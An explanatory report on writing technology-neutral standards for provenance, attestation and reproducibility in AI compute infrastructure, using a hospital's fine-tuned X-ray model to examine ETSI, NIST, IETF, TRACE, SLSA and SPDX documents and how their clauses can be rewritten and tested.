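# Technology-neutral standards for provenance and reproducibility in AI compute infrastructure

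## What must AI compute infrastructure be able to prove, and to whom?

AI compute infrastructure consists of the accelerators, servers, storage, networks and system software that organisations use to train, fine-tune, evaluate and serve AI models. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic these models require, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Most people who depend on a model do not own or see this equipment. They rent it, buy a service that runs on it, or read a test score that somebody else obtained on it. Standards bodies and companies are now writing down what such infrastructure should record and what its operators should be able to prove. They mostly try to write technology-neutral requirements, which state the result to achieve and leave the choice of product or design open.

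Suppose a hospital licenses a model that reads chest X-rays. It fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on 40,000 scans of its own patients, using rented accelerators in a data centre. It then tests the tuned model on 2,000 scans it had held back. The model classifies 1,828 of them correctly, so the hospital reports a score of 91.4 per cent. A year later, a regulator asks what ran, what it ran on, and whether the hospital can get the same score again.

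The company that runs the data centre is the operator, the hospital is its tenant, and the developer that licensed the model is the model owner. Their interests sometimes conflict, and the hospital and the model owner want proof as well as the regulator. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe two very similar situations in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols. A healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to a machine unless it knows the machine is in a good state. A manufacturer might release a model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the receiving device has passed a check. So the hospital and the model owner need evidence before the run, as a condition of handing over the records or the model. The regulator needs evidence long afterwards, when the operator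 may have updated, reassigned or scrapped the machine, so it can use the earlier evidence only if somebody has kept it.

### Four properties

Provenance is a checkable record of where a component, dataset or model came from and what has happened to it since. For the hospital, this covers the version of the licensed model, the 40,000 scans and who labelled them, the training software and the servers. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) call for operators to keep chain-of-custody records that follow data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Recording the arrival is simple bookkeeping, but tracing how one scan affected millions of weights is a research problem, and the draft offers no method for it.

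A trust boundary marks where a party stops relying on other parts of a system to behave well. The hospital needs one between its job and other tenants' jobs on the same machines, and probably another between its patients' scans and the operator's administrators.

Execution integrity means that the stated code ran on the stated inputs without alteration. In this case, the training and test scripts the hospital shows the regulator are the ones that ran, and they ran on the model and scans the hospital names.

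Reproducibility is the ability to obtain a result again, but the term is useful only if someone specifies how close the second result must be to the first. The regulator might demand an identical result, with the same 1,828 scans right. It might accept a tolerance of half a percentage point, or between 1,818 and 1,838 scans right. Or it might ask only for statistical equivalence, meaning a difference no larger than chance would explain. On 2,000 fresh scans of the same kind, a model with a true accuracy of 91.4 per cent would score between about 90.2 and 92.6 per cent nineteen times in twenty.

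None of these properties guarantees another. Suppose that the hospital's records are complete and its code ran exactly as stated, but the operator did not clear the accelerator's memory after the job. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next tenant may then be able to read what is left, in this case patients' scans. The regulator's questions about the score would not reveal this failure of the boundary. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research on Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Used against GPUs, it can substantially degrade a model's accuracy. The model file on disk would still match its provenance record even though the copy in memory that classified the scans had changed. A machine can also faithfully run a model that somebody poisoned before the hospital received it.

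A run can also be perfectly attested but impossible to repeat. (Attestation is signed evidence from a device about its own state, which another party checks before trusting the device.) Fine-tuning normally shows the model its training scans in random order. If nobody kept the random numbers, running the same code again on the same machine gives slightly different weights, and perhaps 1,821 correct scans instead of 1,828. Incidents involving models in service can also be hard to reproduce. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop report lists as one obstacle to forensic work that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. This is practitioners' testimony without a measured rate, but it is what one would expect from how models work.

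Conversely, a score can be identical on every rerun and still be false. If someone altered the test script to skip the hardest scans, every rerun will skip them too. A faulty chip can also cause silent data corruption, an arithmetic error that the chip does not report, and Guo and Tomlinson note that many defective chips escape manufacturing tests. Execution integrity as defined above still holds in this case, because the stated code ran on the stated inputs and nobody altered anything, but the score may be wrong. The hospital would probably learn of the error only from a rerun on another chip or from the operator's own hardware screening.

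### Hashes, signatures and hardware

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file holds one page or a whole model. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single bit produces one that looks unrelated. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than strings, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. Brute force would take about 2^128 attempts. If the hospital records the hash of the model it received, it can show a year later that a given file is that model.

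A digital signature links a file to whoever vouches for it, which a hash alone doesn't do. The signer has two matching keys, one kept private and one published. She signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the matching private key signed this file. The check doesn't prove that the file's contents are true or that the key's owner signed it, since a thief could have used a stolen key.

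Firmware is the software, stored in a device's own chips, that starts the device and controls it from beneath the operating system. Servers, network cards and accelerators each have their own. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because it runs with high privileges and survives reinstalling the operating system or even replacing the disk. Even if the hospital wiped its rented server before starting, firmware that an earlier tenant had tampered with could remain.

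Whatever checks the firmware must itself be checked, and this chain ends at a root of trust, a component that everyone must trust without further proof and from which the other checks start. It may be a small security chip or startup code that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory. Usually, the root of trust hashes the next piece of software before that software runs, that piece does the same for the next, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call each hash a measurement and compare it with a known-good reference value. ETSI is one of the three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises. In its specification *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), the server and the accelerator each have their own root of trust.

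A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system, and from the operator's staff. ETSI uses the generic name hardware-mediated execution environment, or enclave. For the hospital this is the most attractive item on the list, because it is meant to keep the scans unreadable to the company that owns the computer. But the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, points out that attestation from such environments assumes the attacker does not have physical possession of the machine, and the operator does.

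A bill of materials is a structured list of the components and sources that make up a piece of software or a model. It is useful when one of those components turns out to be bad. Guo and Tomlinson recount that in December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch, a common framework for building AI models, through a malicious package named torchtriton on which it depended. An organisation with a bill of materials for every model could look up which models had used that package, rather than having to work it out from memory and old logs.

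### How a standard binds

A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. A standard is a document that a recognised body adopts by consensus, and it is binding only when a contract, a purchaser or a law requires it. A specification sets out exact requirements for a product or format, and can be published by a standards body or a company. Guidance offers advice and sets no requirements. People often use these terms loosely. For example, ETSI (2026) called its document a "Standard" in the headline of its announcement, though it is formally a Technical Specification. ETSI also described the document's security requirements as mandatory, which can only mean mandatory for anyone who wants to claim conformity.

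In such a document, the verb determines how binding each provision is. "Shall" marks a requirement, and a product that fails to meet it does not conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a maker may set aside for good reason and still conform. "May" gives permission. ETSI bans "must" in its documents except in direct quotations, presumably to avoid confusion about whether it is stronger than "shall".

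The difference between requirements and recommendations in the ETSI specification matters a lot to the hospital. The specification requires a platform to have secure boot, which checks the system's software at startup, but only recommends that it be able to verify an AI model's integrity before using it. It requires the platform to log events that concern AI assets and to protect those logs from unauthorised access, but only recommends protecting them from modification. An operator could therefore conform fully without ever checking the model file, and with logs that an authorised administrator can rewrite. A regulator who arrived a year later would then find little evidence.

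The verbs are also harder to interpret than their definitions suggest, because a "shall" can appear inside a recommendation or an example. ETSI only recommends that a platform offer a bill-of-materials service for models, yet it lists several things the service "shall" do, including giving users a proof manifest for the information they submit. The sensible reading is that an operator need not offer the service, but one that does must offer it in this form. Another clause puts the detailed "shall" rules for keeping tenants apart on a shared accelerator under the label "EXAMPLE", and examples in a standard are not ordinarily binding. This is probably a layout mistake, because the general duty to isolate accelerator resources stands outside the example, but an assessor would still have to decide whether the detailed rules are binding.

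Standards writers also distinguish normative text, which a product must satisfy to conform, from informative text, which only explains or gives examples. References and whole annexes can be either. ETSI lists one normative reference, to its own specification on the transparency of AI processing. Its informative references include the internet's main encryption protocol and a common format for bills of materials, and an informative annex describes roots of trust and enclaves. A conforming platform therefore needs secure boot and isolated environments for processing AI assets, but it does not strictly need a trusted execution environment.

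### The main documents

The ETSI specification of May 2026 covers platforms in data centres and edge sites that host AI applications. It sets firm requirements for trust boundaries and for the startup side of execution integrity, but its provisions on provenance are mostly recommendations. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which was open for comment from July to September 2026, is guidance that surveys threats to provenance, boundaries and integrity and suggests remedies. The IETF architecture by Birkholz and colleagues is an informational document, outside the IETF's standards track. It defines how a device (the attester) produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence and a relying party decides what to do. It therefore supports execution integrity and, through that, the decision to let data cross a trust boundary. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence)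 is an open specification for a signed record of what an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, ran and under which policy. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed TRACE, and the Linux Foundation announced in August 2026 that it would host the specification. The record covers both provenance and execution integrity because it includes a hash of the model's weights and a measurement of the environment in which the model ran.

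Guo and Tomlinson write that established standards for AI data centre security are lacking. The ETSI specification came out about two months before their draft, but a first version that new hardly counts as established. TRACE is newer still. Its developers launched it at version 0.1 in June 2026 and warned that later versions might break compatibility. Although TRACE has "compliance" in its name, Mboizi (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that a record does not prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

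None of the four requires reproducibility. ETSI comes nearest, requiring platforms that train models to recover an interrupted training run and resume it after the fault. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique that recomputes only the lost part of a training step. Both measures keep a job going after a failure, but they would not help the hospital reach 91.4 per cent a second time. The TRACE project's published sample record has no field for the random numbers, the test set or the score.

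## How is a standard written so that it names no vendor or product?

The hospital's next fine-tuning run may use a different operator and another maker's accelerators. A contract that required one company's security feature would then be useless, even if the new operator protected the scans better. Standards writers face the same problem on a larger scale, because they write for machines from many makers, including some that nobody has built yet. They mostly deal with it by requiring a result and letting each maker choose how to achieve it.

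### The preference for performance

A performance requirement states the result a product must achieve, while a design requirement prescribes how to build it. For example, "A reader of the log shall be able to detect any later change to it" is a performance requirement. "The operator shall keep the log on write-once discs" is a design requirement, and it would rule out a log that instead stores in each entry the hash of the previous one, even though that method also exposes tampering.

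The preference for performance requirements comes largely from trade policy. A government can keep out foreign goods without a tariff by writing its own manufacturers' designs into its product rules. In the 1979 Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments undertook to specify both mandatory regulations and voluntary standards by performance "wherever appropriate". The present agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), in force since 1995, keeps this rule for mandatory regulations in Article 2.8, and an annexed code of practice applies it to bodies that write voluntary standards. Article 2.7 asks governments to consider accepting each other's regulations as equivalent when these fulfil the objectives of their own, which they can judge only if those objectives are clear.

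The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) hold their own committees to the same principle. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, their joint drafting manual, tells committees to express requirements in terms of performance whenever possible and to include only requirements that can be objectively verified. It also tells them to describe a product instead of giving its trade name, for example by writing "polytetrafluoroethylene" instead of "Teflon". If a committee cannot avoid a trade name, it adds a note that it does not endorse the product.

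The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to choose standards in Circular A-119, revised in 2016. In the archived text, OMB (2020) instructs agencies to prefer performance standards "where feasible and appropriate", and defines these as standards that state the required results but not the methods for achieving them. A prescriptive standard may specify materials, a method or a way of building the item. OMB recognises that many standards mix the two, and advises agencies to choose those that leave the most flexibility in reaching the result.

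Under this definition, OMB also lets a performance standard specify interfaces so that parts from different makers work together. A standard could therefore specify every byte of a file format and still leave everyone free to choose a product. That freedom may depend on the fixed format, because if the hospital's software can read only one maker's attestation evidence, the hospital can rent only that maker's machines. TRACE, for example, uses one record format for equipment from any vendor.

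### Several meanings of neutrality

Technology neutrality has at least three meanings, according to Winston Maxwell and Marc Bourreau's *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2014). It can mean that a rule describes a result and lets companies choose the technology. It can mean that the same principles apply whatever technology a company uses, so that a call over the internet gets the same treatment as one over a copper line. It can also mean that regulators should not steer the market towards the technology they think best.

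A document can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a standard required every tenant's data to stay inside a hardware-isolated area. It would name no product and treat all makers of such hardware alike, but it would still push the market towards hardware isolation.

*Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Chris Reed, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of neutrality for rules like this. A rule has implementation neutrality if it concerns one technology but favours no particular version of it. It has only potential neutrality if some existing versions fail but their makers could alter them to comply. The distinction matters for accelerators because hardware is slower to change than software. A software company can often change its product in weeks, but a chip maker may need years to add an isolated area to a chip, and its customers may have bought from someone else by then.

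### How writers leave the product out

The basic method is to state a function. In clause 5.1.3.1, ETSI writes that a platform "shall support and implement a secure boot mechanism". ETSI mentions the Trusted Platform Module, a common type of security chip, only in an example, alongside two alternatives. A maker can conform without any of the three if its own mechanism counts as secure boot. Similarly, a platform must protect data in transit from unauthorised exposure and exchange it only with parties it has identified, authenticated and authorised. ETSI names Transport Layer Security (TLS) 1.3, a version of the internet's main encryption protocol, only as an example.

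When requiring a single function would imply a single design, writers can list alternatives. For the connection between a server's main processor and its accelerator, ETSI recommends encryption, isolation of the connection, or both. A maker that puts both chips in one sealed package could rely on isolation and avoid the overhead of encrypting the traffic. Writers can also make a requirement conditional. In a table that ETSI adopts from its standard for consumer devices, many provisions are mandatory only if the product has a certain feature. The password rules, for example, apply only to products that use passwords.

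Writers can also give components generic names. An informative annex to the ETSI specification describes a platform with components such as a hardware-based root of trust and a hardware unique key (a secret value set in the chip at the factory). A note allows vendors to combine components, so a single chip can contain both the server's main processor and the accelerator. But a generic name can be ambiguous where a brand name would not be, so writers need to define it properly. The specification's list of abbreviations defines NPU as "Network Processing Unit", a chip that handles network traffic, although the clauses on accelerators clearly use it for a neural processing unit, a chip for AI models.

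Writers can name products in examples when readers need to know which ones they have in mind. Guo and Tomlinson give NVLink as an example of the fast connections between accelerators in one rack, and Spectrum-X, InfiniBand and Slingshot as examples of the networks between servers. NVLink and Spectrum-X are Nvidia products, Slingshot comes from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and InfiniBand is an industry standard. A disclaimer at the front of their draft states that naming equipment does not imply endorsement or a judgement that it is the best available. Naming products in examples is easy in a guidance document because nobody has to conform to it.

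Examples in a specification need more care, because readers use them to work out what a rule means. ETSI requires makers to disable "external physical interfaces" after manufacture and gives JTAG ports, which engineers use to test and debug chips, as an example. Read literally, the rule would also require makers to disable the network sockets, so no tenant could reach the machine. It would also make the next requirement, for access control on the physical interface, pointless. ETSI surely meant debugging ports, but readers can learn this only from the example, and examples are not usually binding.

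A standard can also avoid naming devices by defining roles. In the IETF architecture, any suitable device or organisation can fill the role of attester, verifier or relying party. ETSI is less consistent. It distinguishes model providers from application providers, but an annex maps the platform onto the role of "system operator" in another ETSI standard. This treats equipment as the company that runs it. If the logs turn out to be unprotected, the mapping does not help the hospital decide whether to blame the maker or the operator.

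Cryptographic algorithms pose a different problem, because they can become insecure while the standard that names them is still in use. Writers can leave the choice to a registry, which is a separately maintained public list. In its TLS example, ETSI mentions TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256, an entry in a registry run by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority that combines a particular encryption method, using a 128-bit key, with the SHA-256 hash. If researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-256, the registry could stop recommending that entry and list a successor, and ETSI would not have to change its requirement. The drawback is that the requirement alone no longer determines how strong the encryption is, since ETSI asks for "appropriate selection" of algorithms and somebody still has to decide what is appropriate.

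A general standard can stay neutral by leaving specific choices to profiles. A profile is a companion document that narrows the standard to exact choices for one use or technology. NIST publishes a similar document called an overlay, which adapts a set of security controls to one type of system. Guo and Tomlinson intend to draw on NIST's 2026 overlay for high-performance computing systems, which run large scientific simulations, in developing guidelines for AI data centres.

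Without a profile, a standard can leave unclear which platforms its requirements cover, as the ETSI specification does. Its main text requires every platform that trains models to offer recovery of interrupted training, and every platform to offer protection for AI-related logs. Notes then add that recovery "should be a requirement" for data centres and training platforms, and log protection for data centres. These notes are redundant unless ETSI means to exempt edge sites (small installations close to where people use the results), in which case the main text is wrong. A one-page profile for edge sites would have made clear whether they are exempt.

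### Rewriting a clause, step by step

Suppose a hospital group's purchasing rules contain the clause "Servers shall use vendor X's confidential mode." Vendor X's competitors cannot meet it. The clause also doesn't specify what the mode protects, or from whom, so vendor X could weaken the mode in its next firmware release and its servers would still comply. An assessor could do little more than check that the mode is on.

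The natural first correction is to delete the name, which leaves "Servers shall use a trusted execution environment." Any maker of such environments can now compete, but this is still a design requirement, and it does not cover the accelerators, which do most of the computation on the scans.

The writer should therefore ask what the group wanted the mode for, and write that down as an objective:

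> While processing a tenant's data and models, the platform shall prevent others from reading them, or from altering them undetected.

"Platform" now takes in the accelerator and its connection to the server. However, no computer can withstand every conceivable attacker, and two assessors would probably imagine different ones. The clause needs a threat model, which describes the attacker:

> The attacker is another tenant, or a person with administrator rights over the host operating system, the hypervisor or the management network. The attacker can run any software that these rights allow, but does not open or modify the hardware.

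The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The last few words of the clause are a large concession, because the operator has physical possession of the machine. A buyer who worries that the operator's technician could use a probe on the hardware needs a stronger clause. But the group can now see the concession and argue about it, which it could not do when the clause only named a product.

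Next comes evidence, because the hospital cannot walk into the data centre and look:

> Before the tenant releases a decryption key, the platform shall send the tenant fresh, signed evidence. The evidence shall identify every hardware, firmware and software component that can read or alter the unencrypted data. The tenant shall be able to check the evidence without relying on the operator's word.

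Evidence is fresh if, for example, it includes a random number the tenant has just sent. Otherwise an operator could replay an old report from when the machine was in good order.

Finally, the clause needs a test that two laboratories would carry out in the same way:

> An assessor with the attacker's rights shall place a random 32-byte marker in a tenant's data, run a job, and search for the marker in everything those rights allow the assessor to read. The assessor shall also try to alter the data during the job and the software before the job starts. The platform passes if the marker never appears, if every alteration of the data either stops the job or has no effect, and if altered software never receives the key.

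A 32-byte marker can take 2^256 values. Even if the assessor searches 10 terabytes, or about 2^43 positions, the chance of finding the marker by coincidence is roughly 2^-213. Finding it therefore shows that the data leaked, but failing to find it is weaker evidence that the data did not. The software may have converted the scan to another number format before leaking it, so the assessor should search for the marker in other formats too. The search would also miss side channels, through which an attacker infers data from signs such as timing or power use. A stricter clause could add tests for particular side channels, though nobody could list them all.

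Three hypothetical vendors sell different designs. Vendor X's server has a confidential mode in which the processor encrypts the memory of each virtual machine, but the accelerator beside it is an ordinary one that receives its data unencrypted. Vendor Y encrypts memory in a similar way, gives the accelerator its own isolated area, encrypts the traffic between the processor and accelerator, and sends the tenant evidence about both. Vendor Z does not encrypt memory. It gives each tenant a whole server with no hypervisor or administrator accounts, and a security chip reports directly to the tenant on all the firmware and software.

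| Design | "Vendor X's confidential mode" | "A trusted execution environment" | The rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: protected processor, ordinary accelerator | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Y: protected processor, accelerator and connection | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Z: dedicated server without administrators | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The original clause wrongly allows the design in which an administrator can read the scans on their way to the accelerator, and excludes the two that keep administrators out.

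Whether vendor Z passes depends on details that the test would have to check. Servers commonly contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it works independently of the operating system and can change startup settings and install firmware. On vendor Z's server, this controller must have no route to the memory, and the memory must clear itself at every restart. Otherwise an administrator could restart the machine with other software and read whatever remained. Because vendor Z's memory is not encrypted, its evidence must also list every device on the board that can reach the memory, which means more components than vendor Y has to list.

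Vendor Y's design resembles one in ETSI's informative annexes, in which neither the platform's root administrator nor the hypervisor's administrator can access the tenant's environment. In ETSI's nine steps for creating that environment, the server's enclave checks the accelerator's measurements and then signals to the platform's management software that the environment is ready. None of the steps sends the result of this check to the tenant. A platform built from these steps alone would probably meet the rewritten clause's objective but fail its evidence requirement.

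### Is neutral text too vague to test?

A requirement broad enough to fit every design may give an assessor nothing definite to check. ETSI seems to acknowledge this problem in a note that describes its fifteen reference points, which are connections between a platform's internal components, as "not testable" and advisory.

This note proves less than it seems to because it concerns the inside of the product. Vendors may combine components, so a given connection may not exist separately, and testing for it would impose a design. The assessor of the rewritten clause needs to know what an administrator can read, not how vendor Y's chips exchange data.

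A more serious problem is that some binding requirements are vague. ETSI requires "secure and isolated environments" for processing AI assets but does not describe the attacker. Only the informative annex mentions the two administrators whom the environment should keep out. A platform that separates its tenants but lets an administrator read everything might therefore pass at one laboratory and fail at another. Secure boot is not among the four terms the specification formally defines, so an assessor must decide whether a platform has to refuse to start altered software or may start it and record the alteration. Secure boot usually means refusing, but the clause does not specify this.

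The clauses that are easiest to test tend to be the least neutral. ETSI prohibits remote access by accounts with root privilege, which gives full control of the system. An assessor can check this in minutes by trying to log in. But the rule covers only one way of organising privileges, so a system that divides full control among several accounts would pass even if all of them were open to the internet. OMB warns agencies that a standard may contain too much detail or too little, and asks them to consider whether they could enforce it.

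Neutral text can still be precise. The rewritten clause names no product and has definite conditions for passing. However, it is almost 200 words long, up from seven, and testing it requires a skilled assessor with administrator rights, whereas someone could check the original by looking at a setting. A standards body can move such tests into a separate document. ETSI did this for consumer devices, in a specification that describes how laboratories should assess each provision of the main standard. ETSI's specification for AI platforms contains no test procedures. It reproduces a form on which suppliers of consumer devices declare which provisions they support, but the form records only the supplier's claim.

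### Can neutral text favour one design covertly?

A rule can name no vendor or product and still describe one technology. A 1999 European Union directive defined an "advanced electronic signature" purely by function. The signature had to identify the signer, remain under the signer's sole control and reveal any later change to the data. Digital signatures made with a private key fitted this description closely, but scanned signatures did not.

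Some of ETSI's provisions raise the same suspicion. Where tenants share an accelerator, ETSI recommends isolating them by hardware instead of software, so that each tenant has its own computing units and memory rather than taking turns. This favors makers whose accelerators can be divided that way. ETSI also recommends hardware-bound decryption, which lets only a platform with a designated accelerator decrypt a model. This benefits model owners, because a customer with an edge device cannot copy the model to another machine. But if the hospital wanted to change accelerators, it would have to ask the model owner to encrypt the model again. Requiring bit-identical results would also make it harder for the hospital to change accelerators, since different chips can round the same sum differently.

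A less obvious choice in the bill-of-materials service is that a platform offering it must provide the signing key itself. The hospital might prefer to sign its own records so that the operator could not issue false ones, but the wording does not allow this.

ETSI only recommends hardware isolation and hardware-bound decryption, so a maker without them still conforms, but a cautious buyer may copy a recommendation into a contract as a requirement. A better defence of the recommendation is that hardware isolation may be safer. Guo and Tomlinson describe breakout attacks, in which an attacker escapes from a virtual machine and reaches the host or neighbouring memory. Isolation that the chip enforces can hold even if the software around it fails. If hardware isolation is safer, ETSI could replace its preference for hardware with a requirement based on the threat: "A tenant that gains control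 of the host software shall not be able to read another tenant's accelerator memory." Most software isolation would fail this requirement because of a weakness that anyone could demonstrate, but a software design that withstood the attack would pass.

The way writers describe the problem can also introduce favouritism. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among tenants, model owners and operators, citing an Nvidia white paper on confidential computing, which Nvidia's accelerators support. The hospital's situation shows that the dilemma is real, and several of Nvidia's competitors also sell confidential computing. However, Guo and Tomlinson define confidential computing as processing inside a hardware-based trusted execution environment, which excludes homomorphic encryption, a mathematical technique for computing on data without decrypting it.

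The rewritten clause should be tested the same way. Under homomorphic encryption, an administrator sees only encrypted scans, so the design would keep them secret without protected hardware. But anyone who can compute on encrypted data can also change it, and the hospital might not notice when it decrypted the result. The design would therefore fail the clause unless it also included a proof that the computation was correct. A hardware design with the same weakness would fail too, because the objective covers alteration as well as reading.

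A standard that names no vendor can still favour a company whose patent is needed to meet it. OMB counts a standard that includes patented technology as a voluntary consensus standard only if suitable licensing policies govern it and no single interest dominates the process that produces it. The draft by Guo and Tomlinson includes a call for patent holders to come forward, and NIST may ask them to promise licences on reasonable terms or free of charge. ETSI keeps a public database of patents that their owners have declared essential to its standards, but it has not searched for others. A maker therefore cannot tell from the specification alone whether it will need a competitor's licence to conform.

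## What must be recorded about the origin of hardware, software, data and models?

A purchasing clause can be neutral and testable without specifying what the operator must record. When the regulator asks what produced the hospital's score of 91.4 per cent, a full answer covers the server and its accelerators, their firmware, the training software, the scans and the model the hospital started from. No single party knows all of this, since the chip maker knows which chips it made but only the hospital knows who labelled the scans.

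### Hardware and firmware

A serial number is the simplest record of where a component came from, but anyone who can read the number can copy it onto a counterfeit. Makers therefore put a secret in the device that the device can use without revealing it. In the informative annex of the ETSI specification, the server and each accelerator have a hardware unique key, which is the device's identity credential and can be used to generate its other keys. One of those can be the private key of a signing pair. The maker then signs a component certificate, a short file stating that the matching public key belongs to an accelerator of a given model and serial number.

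On delivery, the buyer sends the accelerator a random number, the accelerator signs it with its private key, and the buyer checks the signature against the certificate. A counterfeit with a copied certificate fails this check because it lacks the private key.

The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the Trusted Platform Module, defines a similar certificate for whole machines. The server's maker lists the components it installed, links the list to the server's security chip and signs it. The buyer's software reads which components are present and compares them with the list. If somebody swapped a network card in a warehouse, its serial number would not match the one listed. When the operator replaces a failed part, somebody has to sign a supplementary certificate, or the list will no longer match the machine.

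These checks cover only parts that report an identity. A chip that an attacker solders onto the board to tap a connection reports none, so the comparison would not reveal it. The comparison would also miss a compromised part that the maker fitted unknowingly, because the maker's certificate would list that part as genuine.

A firmware maker signs each release and can publish its hash, which the buyer compares with the hash of the firmware that arrived. To check whether the machine still starts with that firmware a year later, the buyer can use measured boot, which hashes each piece of software at startup.

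A delivery check reveals little about what happened to hardware before it arrived. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), a bill-of-materials format maintained by a Linux Foundation community, proposes a chain of custody for hardware. Each party that assembles the machine, integrates it or loads its operating system adds an entry, and at startup the system verifies the chain of hashes before it initialises the chip. SPDX also suggests registering each device with its batch number and component identifiers, so that a maker can recall a faulty batch. If the maker of the hospital's accelerators found that one batch made silent arithmetic errors, the hospital could check whether its run had used any accelerators from that batch.

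The vocabulary for such records is still a draft. SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate of version 3.1 in January, with new parts for hardware and supply chains, and warned that some features might change or be removed before the final version. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) writes that a hardware bill of materials in this version links the silicon to the board and its firmware, and these to the operating system and applications above. Bennet, who co-chairs the project's group on AI and datasets, also lists GPU shipment tracking among the examples planned for the next candidate.

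ETSI's binding requirements do not include a record of where the hardware came from. The hospital rents the machine and was not there when the operator unpacked it, so it has to take the operator's word about the inspection. It can still ask for the certificates and send its own random number to each accelerator.

### Software

The hospital's training framework reached it as a package that somebody else built from source code. Reading the public source would not tell the hospital whether the package really came from it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades the evidence for this. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

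| Level | Requirement | Tampering it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | Provenance that shows how somebody built the package | None, but it helps to catch mistakes |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The build platform is also hardened | Tampering during the build |

At L1, the provenance can be an unsigned file, so anyone who replaces the package can replace the file too. It still helps a developer who has released the wrong version by accident. At L2, an attacker who breaks into the download server can swap the package but cannot sign matching provenance, because the build platform has the key. A malicious build script inside the platform might still steal the signing key or contaminate files that other builds use. L3 therefore requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and keep the key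 out of reach of user-written build steps.

SLSA provenance is normally an in-toto attestation. In-toto is an open-source framework for signed statements about software, in which "attestation" has a broader meaning than hardware makers give it. The statement contains the package's name and hash, the platform that built it, the source version and the build settings. Before installing the framework, the hospital checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the package it downloaded, and confirms that the platform and source are the ones it expected. The last check is necessary because an attacker can get a valid signature by building malicious code on a reputable platform.

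In-toto can also link several steps. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a link file with the hashes of the step's input and output files. If somebody alters a file between two steps, its hash going into the second step no longer matches its hash coming out of the first.

In the torchtriton attack on PyTorch, the attackers published their own package under the name of a real PyTorch dependency, in a public index that took precedence over PyTorch's own. They could not have produced provenance from PyTorch's build platform, so an installer that required it would have rejected the package. But PyTorch itself could have met L3 throughout the attack, because a package's level doesn't cover its dependencies.

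Build L3 also does not protect against malicious source code, which a hardened platform will build as written. SLSA version 1.2 adds a separate Source Track to address this. Level 2 of that track covers the code's history and provenance, and Level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls on changes.

A training run resembles a software build. It takes scans, a starting model and a script, and produces weights. The Build profile of SPDX already has fields for parameters, start and end times, environment variables and the configuration file hash, which also apply to training. A package builder can often check a package by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, but this check is unreliable for training because a second run usually produces different weights.

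### Data and models

The hospital cannot put 40,000 patients' scans into a record that outsiders will read. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the data's identifiers, hashes, versions, preprocessing steps and access conditions instead of the data itself. The hospital could list the hash of every scan with its label, and then hash the list. If a patient later asked whether the hospital had trained on her scan, it could look for the scan's hash in the list.

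The hospital also needs fields for facts that a hash does not convey, such as how it collected the scans. SPDX added such fields in version 3.0 (April 2024), with one profile for AI models and one for datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36, although the paper's separate counts of 20 for models and 18 for datasets add up to 38. The group dropped many of the others because most organisations do not keep such detailed information.

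The dataset fields cover the source and size of the data, how it was collected and prepared, known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. The model fields cover the type of model, its settings, its measured performance, its limitations and free text about its training. Users of third-party models will struggle to complete these fields. In a trial at a large multinational software company, automated searches of public sources could fill only 40 per cent of the fields for such models. The hospital would have to get the rest from the developer, preferably by contract.

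Very few of the new fields describe the computers. SPDX has fields for the energy used in training (*trainingEnergyConsumption*), fine-tuning and inference (running the finished model), but energy use does not identify the machine. Eight accelerators drawing 700 watts each for three hours use 16.8 kilowatt-hours, and so do sixteen drawing 350 watts each for the same time. Someone writing a record could name the accelerators in the free text about training, but software could not reliably find them there.

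Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners without showing them the draft fields. They report that the extension covers everything the practitioners asked for except configuration and deployment, which they left to version 3.1. They are generous in counting the request for "hardware" as covered by the energy fields and a field for sensors. For the hospital's data, the sensor would be the X-ray machine.

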